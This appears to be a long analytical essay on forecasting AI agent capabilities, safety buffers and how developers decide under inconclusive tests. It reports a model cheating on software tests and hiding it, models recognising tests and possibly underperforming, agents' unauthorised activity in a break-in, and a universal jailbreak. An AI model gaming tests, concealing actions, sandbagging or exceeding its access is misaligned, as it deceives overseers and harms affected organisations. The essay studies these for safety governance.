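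They tried two measures of general ability. One is an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is a combination of scores on many tests, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Ruan and co-authors introduced this approach as "observational scaling laws" in an earlier study, where PC-1 accounted for about 80% of the variation.

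With release date x and general ability z, the forecast has two parts:

z = c · x + d

score = σ(e · z + f)

The straight line represents the assumed steady improvement of the best models over time. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. As a result, a rise from 10% to 50% takes as long as a rise from 50% to 90%, and the forecast changes fastest around 50%.

To measure the errors, Pimpale and colleagues put 38 models in order of release, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the later ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points. (It is the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily.)

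| Starting point | Score directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

In both two-step methods, forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute, probably because release date also reflects better algorithms. But the six tests in this comparison were sets of questions and instructions, and few models were at the frontier in each period. The errors for agents could be larger.

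Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how agents would do in January 2026. Their simple harness had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they forecast that agents would solve 54% of tasks in the simple harness and 87% in the best public harnesses. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, they forecast 55% in the simple harness and 66% in the best public ones. They attributed the smaller gap on Cybench to how little work anyone had done on harnesses for it.

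The higher forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly accurate. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6 points below the forecast and well within the backtest's errors. But the two forecasts were 33 points apart, and anyone using them had to know which to rely on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, so assumptions about the harness mattered several times as much as the trend's typical error.

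A model's release date stays the same when its harness changes or it gets a new tool, so the date can't be used to predict the effect of either change. The method can show a reviewer how large the gap is between a plain agent and a well-equipped one, but not which tool will close it. Pimpale and colleagues also left out the effect of letting models reason for longer, and warned that this might make their forecasts too low.

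### From a thousand requests to a million

Some additions expose an agent to more people without changing its abilities. A developer may test an agent on 1,000 requests and then release it to customers who send millions. As with the 300 clean runs of the email tool, zero failures in testing only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, so a forecast needs more information than whether each run failed.

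Jones, Tong and co-authors described one source of it in 2025, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers can calculate the chance that it will give a particular harmful answer even if they never see it do so. They calculate this chance for each test request and look at the highest value in the sample. A larger sample is likely to include a more provocative request, so the highest value rises with the number of requests, n. The method assumes that it does so in a regular way:

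ln(1/p_max) = c · n^(−k)

Here p_max is the highest chance for any request in the sample, and testers estimate c and k from smaller samples. In an invented example, the highest chance is one in a billion among 100 requests and one in a million among 1,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from nine to six. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Requests | Highest chance for a single request |
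|---|---|
| 100, measured | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000, measured | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000, forecast | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000, forecast | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000, forecast | 1.7% |

A tester who only counted harmful answers would almost certainly have seen none in the first 1,000 requests. Jones and co-authors reported that they could forecast several kinds of unwanted behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of requests they had tested.

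The extrapolation holds only while the kinds of requests stay the same. Attackers choose their requests, so they can find the ones that provoke harmful behavior much sooner than ordinary customers would. A new tool also changes what people ask for. Agents are harder to forecast because harm may follow from a long series of actions, whose probability depends on what the tools return as well as on the model. Companies that rent a model often can't see its output probabilities at all.

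### A trend that bent twice

Forecasts based on past trends can become outdated quickly, as they have in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, it had tested models that exceeded both trends.

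If h is the current length and T the doubling time, the forecast for t months ahead is

h(t) = h · 2^(t/T)

An agent that can manage a five-hour task needs two doublings to manage a 20-hour one, which takes 16 months at the original rate and a little over nine months at the revised rate. If a company had scheduled its next review for a year ahead, the review would come before the agent could manage 20-hour tasks under the first estimate, but after it under the second.

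A few new models above the trend line could mean that progress has sped up again, or that developers made a single large advance and will return to the old rate from a higher level. The newest results can't settle which explanation is right, and the two lead to very different forecasts a year ahead. Reviewers should shorten the interval between reviews as soon as a model lands clearly above the trend, without waiting for enough new models to estimate the trend better.

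### Eleven hours or 270

A trend is also unreliable if the measurements in it are unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its usual suite of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

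Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. This gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time at tasks of that length. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and a third treatment gave 71 hours. Tabbit (2026), a site that summarises model tests, lists a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate. 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

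The readings differ so much partly because the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. If a model seems to succeed on most of the longest tasks, that length lies outside the test, and METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the highest reading is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR did not regard any of the three readings as a reliable measurement.

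The choice of scoring rule can shift a forecast by a year and a half. The estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours for the same model are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. At the lowest estimate, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

The right reading depends on what the reviewer wants to forecast. A company that wants its software fixed should count cheating as failure, because cheating won't produce working software. But for a reviewer worried about an agent escaping its restrictions, a low score for honest work could be falsely reassuring, because the agent has just found flaws in a test environment and hidden the evidence.

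### How wide the safety buffer has to be

Developers can allow for poor forecasts with a safety buffer. Besides the growth until the next review, it has to cover any error in the starting measurement. If r is the expected growth and u is how many times higher the true level might be than the measured one, then the buffer b must satisfy

b ≥ r · u

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how large the buffer would have to be. Even on the lowest reading, the upper end of the interval was 3.5 times the estimate. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, six months of growth multiplies the horizon by another 2.4. A buffer in task length would then have to be about 8.6x, compared with 2.4x if the measurement were exact. If the dangerous level were 100 hours, the alarm threshold would have to be just under 12 hours. Anthropic's former 6x buffer isn't comparable because it was measured in Effective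 Compute. A new tool that doubled the horizon would double the required buffer.

In October 2024, Anthropic conceded that it couldn't predict its buffer with confidence, but it thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The assumption of smooth improvement looks weaker now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its case on misalignment. Propensities matter for forecasting because all the methods described so far predict when an ability will appear. Even if they worked perfectly, they could miss a model becoming more willing to use that ability.

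The steps between Anthropic's models have also varied in size. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that an unreleased model improved noticeably on many internal tasks, but by less than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. A buffer based on the average step would have been too narrow for Mythos. One based on the largest step so far is safer, but it causes more false alarms and still assumes that the next step won't be larger.

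Outside scrutiny of this case has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess the report's reasoning but had no independent measurements of how abruptly the models change.

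### Perplexity as an early warning

OpenAI proposed shared perplexity thresholds on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In the original proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for such thresholds. They also want limits on how far AI systems exceed people in intelligence, and these limits could change over time.

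OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay from 22 November, Pachocki matches values on OpenAI's internal code with abilities that appeared around them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
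| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The last row gives a window in which to expect new abilities, but Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which ones will appear and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also says that nobody could have predicted that the earlier abilities would appear at those values. Developers could therefore use a perplexity threshold to decide when to stop and examine a model, but they would still need other tests to find out what it can do, and a separate judgement about harm.

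Perplexity has already failed to reflect one large change in capability. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, and most of its progress came after pretraining. A developer that relied on perplexity alone would have seen little reason for a new review during that time.

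Log-perplexity values are hard to compare between models partly because models divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 80, but one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, so the first seems much better. OpenAI changed how its models divide text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still have to agree on which text to use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a separate objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

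Even a perfect model could not fully predict the next word, so the number has a floor, but no one knows how low it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that floor. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 38% of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.60, and 60% if it were 0.66. If so, evenly spaced thresholds could allow larger and larger gains in intelligence between reviews. Pachocki has not proposed a value or a date for the first limit.

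There is still a reasonable case for using perplexity. According to Pachocki, pretraining creates latent abilities, which developers later bring out with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If so, a lower perplexity would mean that a good harness could bring out more abilities, which is a reason to test the new model with the strongest tools available.

### Forecasting what a tool will add

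The published measure can't register a new tool or harness. Perplexity calculated for the whole agent would reflect some additions, but not others that add risk. If the agent could search a company's code before predicting the next line, its predictions would improve and its perplexity would fall. A harness with better memory would also lower it. But a payment tool or an email account supplies no information about the next word, so the agent's perplexity would stay the same even though it could now send money or leak customer records.

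None of the other forecasting methods takes a particular tool as an input either. A reviewer can learn more by supplying the tool's result by hand. In the break-in example, testers would let the agent through the login check at a simulated company and see how often it completed the rest of the attack. With the better writing, it would succeed about 34% of the time. A tool that got the agent past the login check could therefore add at most about 34 percentage points to the attack's success rate, and one that worked one time in 20 would add about 1.7.

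Such a test is inexpensive and needs no access to the weights, so a company that rents its model can run the test before connecting the model to anything. It also separates the two forecasts: testers measure how far the agent gets once it has the missing piece, and security staff estimate how often the real tool would supply that piece and what an intruder could then do.

The estimate covers only attacks that someone has thought of. Besides using a tool to supply the one missing result, the agent may use it at other steps or for other purposes. An email account that testers added to help the agent report bugs might also let it reset a password, raising that step's chance of success from 40% to almost certain. The testers can find some of these uses by giving the agent a working copy of the tool in a closed environment and letting it choose when to use it. They can then observe how the agent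 uses the tool on those tasks instead of forecasting it.

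## Deciding when the tests are inconclusive

Even a careful test can leave reviewers unsure whether an agent has crossed a capability threshold. The agent may complete some dangerous tasks and fail others, or fail in a way that suggests the testers equipped it badly. More testing may settle the question, but the organisation has to decide what to do with the agent in the meantime. That decision depends largely on whether the organisation requires proof that the agent has crossed the threshold or proof that it hasn't.

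### Who has to prove what

An inconclusive test leaves a model with its existing safeguards if the developer requires proof that the model has crossed a threshold, but leads to stronger safeguards if the developer requires proof that it hasn't. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took the stricter approach, requiring the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if staff couldn't show that it was far enough below.

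A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold is more likely to release a dangerous model without enough protection, and it can't take the model back once it has published the weights. If it instead requires proof of safety, it is more likely to put unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model. Those safeguards may block legitimate questions from biologists, take up staff time and delay sales. Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to ignore alarms.

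The same choice comes up in legislation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece hostile to Anthropic, describes a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An inconclusive test result would almost never meet that standard. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block any release or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". This is a much lower standard, but it doesn't specify who would have to prove what.

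A reviewer can also set the standard of proof between these extremes, by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given all the evidence. Let H be the loss if it has crossed and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Stronger safeguards are worth having when

P · H > (1 − P) · C

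which is the same as

P > C / (C + H)

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards whenever P is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1%. Nobody can measure H well for a catastrophe that has never happened, so these figures are rough at best. But waiting until a crossing is more likely than not makes sense only if a false alarm is at least as bad as a missed crossing.

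### How much a negative result reassures

Suppose that, before testing, reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Their test detects 80% of crossings, and it also raises a false alarm for 20% of models that have not crossed. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Crossed | Not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 |
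| Test raises no alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Of the 740 models that pass, 20 have crossed the threshold, so a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of having crossed it. For a model that triggers an alarm, the chance is only 31%, which is one reason developers follow up with slower tests by specialists.

In general, if π is the probability before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

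P(crossed | no alarm) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Now suppose that the testers used weak prompts or a poor harness, so the test detects only 50% of crossings. It then misses 50 of the 100 models that have crossed, and the probability that a model has crossed after a negative result is 50/770, or 6.5%. This is above the 4.8% cut-off, so the result would not justify keeping the existing safeguards, although a negative result from the well-run test would. The two results could look identical in a report that gives only the score, so reviewers also need an estimate of the detection rate. One way to get it is to give the testers an older model whose abilities are now well known and count how many of those abilities they find.

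A negative result also becomes less reassuring as models approach a threshold, because the probability before the test is higher:

| Probability before the test | After a negative result, 80% detection | After a negative result, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 38% |

A test that was good enough for last year's model may be too weak for this year's.

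Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt can detect what the first one missed. With 80% detection and independent errors, a second negative result would cut the probability from 2.7% to 0.7%. If the second team uses the same prompts and harness and makes the same mistakes, the probability stays at 2.7%. A second team should therefore choose its own methods.

### Agents that recognise a test

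Some agents can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A capability test is still valid if the agent recognises it, unless the agent deliberately underperforms. Propensity tests are easier to invalidate, because the agent only has to behave better than it would in ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Tests were easier to recognise in agents' transcripts than in ordinary conversations. Because the models were asked to look for tests, the study shows that they could recognise one, but not how often they would consider the possibility unprompted.

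In about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's 2025 safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved worse in some of the tests, so at least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. The 13% figure probably underestimates how often the model recognised a test, since it could do so without saying so. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

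The effect on a capability test is easy to work out. If an agent recognises a test with probability a, and then hides the dangerous ability with probability s, the detection rate falls to

d′ = d · (1 − a · s)

With d = 80% and both a and s at 50%, detection falls to 60%. A negative result then lowers a 10% prior to 5.3%, just above the 4.8% cut-off. The values of a and s are invented. In practice s is the hardest number to estimate, because an agent that successfully hides an ability looks the same as one that lacks it.

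Testers can base their tests on real tasks, check the agent's reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use. They can also train the model a little on the dangerous task, since an ability that appears after very few examples was probably there already. These methods help, but a reviewer should still give a pass less weight if the agent showed that it had recognised the test.

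### Four decisions without proof

Developers have had to make this kind of decision several times.

| Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons | Released it with stricter safeguards than any earlier model |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry anyway |
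| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic judged that it had not crossed an AI research threshold, but found this hard to be sure of | Published a report on the risk of sabotage |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and later found that the model met it | Paused some internal work, then restricted the release |

In the two cases from 2025, the companies accepted the risk of a false alarm. They could do so and still release the models to customers because the stricter safeguards were ready. Nobody can tell from later experience whether those safeguards were necessary, because little would happen whether the safeguards worked or the models were harmless anyway.

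The threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 concerned a model's ability to do AI research. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company published the sabotage report it had promised so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone.

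This was a reasonable compromise, since the report included much of the work that a crossing would have required. It also exposed a weakness in the stricter burden of proof, which requires a developer to act as if a crossing had occurred unless it can confidently rule one out. Because there was no fixed standard for "confidently", Anthropic could admit to growing doubt and still record a negative finding.

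Later testing settled the question for only one of the four models, Astra. OpenAI gave its first warning on 7 August, and eleven days later its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. The positive finding came on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

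If OpenAI had required proof of a crossing before it restricted anything, its staff could have kept using Astra under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. The precaution turned out to be justified, and the early warning was useful despite its uncertainty. But one success doesn't show how often such warnings are right, and the test calculation suggests that many will be false.

### A threshold met by forecast

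In November 2026, Anthropic went further and declared a threshold met before it had found any model that met it. The declaration appeared in a filing for investors, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the filing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
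- On 2 November, it added that it had in fact missed such an acceleration in the past. This version also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

The threshold concerns how fast AI improves, and Anthropic's policy offers two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic relied on, is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified in April that it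 means progress in the abilities of AI systems overall, so a doubling of its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

The day before the November declaration, Anthropic published the System Card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which says the company doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected rate of progress.

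Measurements of that rate were inconclusive. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After such a result, a company could wait if its policy required proof of a crossing, but not if it required proof that no crossing had occurred, because 1.97 is too close to 2.

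METR's later study didn't settle the matter. According to Tech Trenches, its researchers spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and estimated that ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimated range runs from well below to well above a doubling, and well-specified tasks are only part of what Anthropic's threshold covers.

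Counting forecasts as evidence lets a company act before finished models' scores confirm a doubling. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic's policy for this situation is to work towards "eyes on everything", a state in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic alignment testing. According to the filing, Anthropic is still evaluating the implications.

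### Why Anthropic paused general releases

Less than three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced several delays. Some of the coverage ran them together, but they concerned different activities:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests and answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".
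- It had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls.
- It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, gives the main reasons as securing the model's weights and improving its alignment.

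The six weeks in the headlines refer to the training delay, which Anthropic may extend. The pause in general releases has no fixed end because it lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Amodei said Anthropic delayed training proactively, not because of a security incident.

Anthropic paused the release because it had found that its safeguard classifiers fell short of what more capable models need. The reasons given don't include the AI research threshold. A developer may be quite sure what a model can do and still have to hold it back for lack of evidence that the safeguards work.

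### Decision rights and commercial pressure

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which the board can reverse. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic set up the Trust so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors.

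The trustees have since gained more power to scrutinise these decisions. Anthropic says version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and requires regular briefings. None of these powers lets the trustees block a release, though they may be able to apply pressure through the directors they choose. In early 2026, Anthropic also expanded the channels employees can use to report breaches of the policy and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

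At both companies, the people with the final say lead a business that wants to sell the model. The cut-off formula can show how this might distort a decision. Suppose that a missed crossing would cost society 20 times as much as a false alarm, but only a quarter of that loss would fall on the company. From the company's point of view H is then only 5C, and the cut-off rises from 4.8% to

C / (C + 5C) = 1/6 ≈ 17%

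A purely self-interested company would then release the model without stronger safeguards after either negative result in the earlier example, at 2.7% or 6.5%. It could do this without anyone lying, by requiring stronger evidence of danger than the public would.

Anthropic's delays are some evidence against that cynical view. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

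The financial cost of the delays to Anthropic is hard to judge. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, puts the rise at 15.9% by the close. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly didn't punish the company for it.

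Outsiders see much less than the people who decide. Tech Trenches objects that no one outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so it probably didn't invent the delay for the essay. But readers can't check how long the delay lasted or what ended it.

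The declaration about the threshold was also easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, and it listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions prevent the public from seeing some of the evidence behind a decision based on forecasts.

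### The case for fixed rules

People who want fixed rules argue that a company should decide how to handle inconclusive tests before it has a valuable model waiting, when nobody knows which answer will be expensive. Once a model is waiting, every week of delay costs money, competitors may be about to release something, and managers can always find a reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. A rule doesn't remove this temptation, but employees, regulators and journalists can see when managers give in to it by comparing the decision with the written rule.

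Critics' main example of what goes wrong without such rules is version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Critics can reply that companies have always been free to pause, and that a promise is useful to outsiders because it limits a company's freedom to continue.

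The firmest rules would not depend on findings about what a model can do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance with the cap without judging any model's capabilities, so inconclusive tests would matter less.

Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the 14-day waits, if Anthropic continued them, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the six-week training delay would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are median estimates from his organisation's model, with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, a short wait for every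 new model has more effect than the single training delay, which gets more attention.

Even this rule needs some judgement. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier enough to start the clock, and the trial exempts work on safety and security. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and which is forbidden, and that the essay contains no commitment to have anyone check those decisions.

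### The case for judgement

Defenders of judgement can point out that a rule has to be based on some measure, and the available measures are poor. Anthropic's old policy relied on a sixfold buffer that its staff couldn't verify. A company that follows such a rule exactly may delay a harmless model because of an arbitrary number, then release a dangerous one because the number doesn't cover that model's danger. A reviewer with discretion can consider a poor test harness, an agent that recognised it was being tested, or an expert's well-founded worry.

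Their more interesting argument concerns honesty. The heavier the automatic consequence of declaring a threshold crossed, the stronger the incentive not to declare it. If a finding means safeguards that cost C, the company in the public-spirited version of the example acts at 4.8%. If it means a pause that costs ten times as much, the cut-off becomes

10C / (10C + 20C) = 1/3 ≈ 33%

A strict rule could therefore make a company less likely to find that a threshold has been crossed, especially when the threshold is written in words and the people who interpret it also bear the consequences of the finding. A milder policy might produce earlier and more candid findings.

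The November declaration fits this argument. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on forecasts that it could have kept calling inconclusive, and its policy did not automatically require a pause after such a finding. This one case is limited evidence, though, because the company was also preparing to sell shares, and false or incomplete statements to investors can have legal consequences. Those legal risks may have done more to prompt the declaration than the policy's flexibility did.

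The argument from honesty also has a weakness. If companies declare that an agent has crossed a threshold only when doing so has few consequences for them, the public learns more but gets less protection. The better remedy is to have people who don't bear the consequences make the finding.

I think the most workable rule fixes what happens when a test is inconclusive and leaves reviewers to judge whether it is. A company could promise in advance to restrict access after any inconclusive test, and to keep the restriction until someone outside the product team signs a written explanation of what new evidence justifies lifting it. The company wouldn't need to set an exact number for a dangerous level of ability. Restricting access is also much less disruptive than an automatic pause, so reviewers would have less reason to avoid admitting that they don't know.

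### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding outside evaluators in the company is an attempt to combine the two approaches. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring it, and Anthropic has already committed to giving such evaluators "employee-like access". Johnson names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators working inside the company. Embedded evaluators can judge ambiguous evidence without depending on the model's sales, and they can see material that a published report leaves out. For example, METR calculated a figure of 1.97, while the public report gave only "less than a factor of 2".

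In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that access has been narrower than promised, as at OpenAI. Even companies with nothing embarrassing to hide have trade secrets, and full access is expensive and inconvenient for them. He also supports mandatory risk assessments, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. This is a problem for fixed rules as well as for judgement, because a company can satisfy the wording of a requirement and still leave out what matters.

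An evaluator who disagrees with a company's decision also has no power to stop it. Amodei's proposed law would give that power to the government, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this, but he doesn't think any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Officials would have to interpret the same figures as the company, 2.7% or 6.5%. They would have less reason to hope the model is safe, but they would probably know less about how well the testers had done their work, unless the evaluators inside the company were free to tell them.

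## When a capability is found after approval

After an agent's review, people may find an ability that the testers missed or a behaviour that appears only in real work. The organisation then has to decide which parts of the approval still hold, and whether anyone should keep using the agent in the meantime.

### Four ways it comes to light

The first sign of the capability may come from monitoring, an incident report, an outside researcher or a better way of testing. Reviewers can then find the statement it contradicts in the approval record and reopen that statement, along with anything that depended on it. Suppose reviewers recorded that the expense agent stops when a form rejects a claim, and an accountant later catches it submitting rejected claims by another route. The recorded statement is wrong, and any decision about the payment tool that relied on it is now in doubt, but the tests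 of how well the agent reads receipts are still valid.

Monitoring means checking what an agent does while people use it, usually with software that alerts a person to suspicious cases. Staff first have to find out whether an alert is genuine. If it is, and the reviewers had concluded that the agent couldn't or wouldn't behave that way, the review should reopen even if the agent did no harm.

Incident reports often arrive after the damage, from people who don't know which agent caused it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Reviewers who receive such a report should preserve the logs and search them for similar behaviour elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity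 broadly since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Outside researchers tend to find weaknesses in safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that specialists at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on many kinds of request. Such a finding reopens the review of the safeguards, even though the model is no more capable than before. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem and that its outside testers confirmed this, but the Institute couldn't properly test the final version. The people who found a weakness are well placed to check the repair because they know which other approaches nearly worked.

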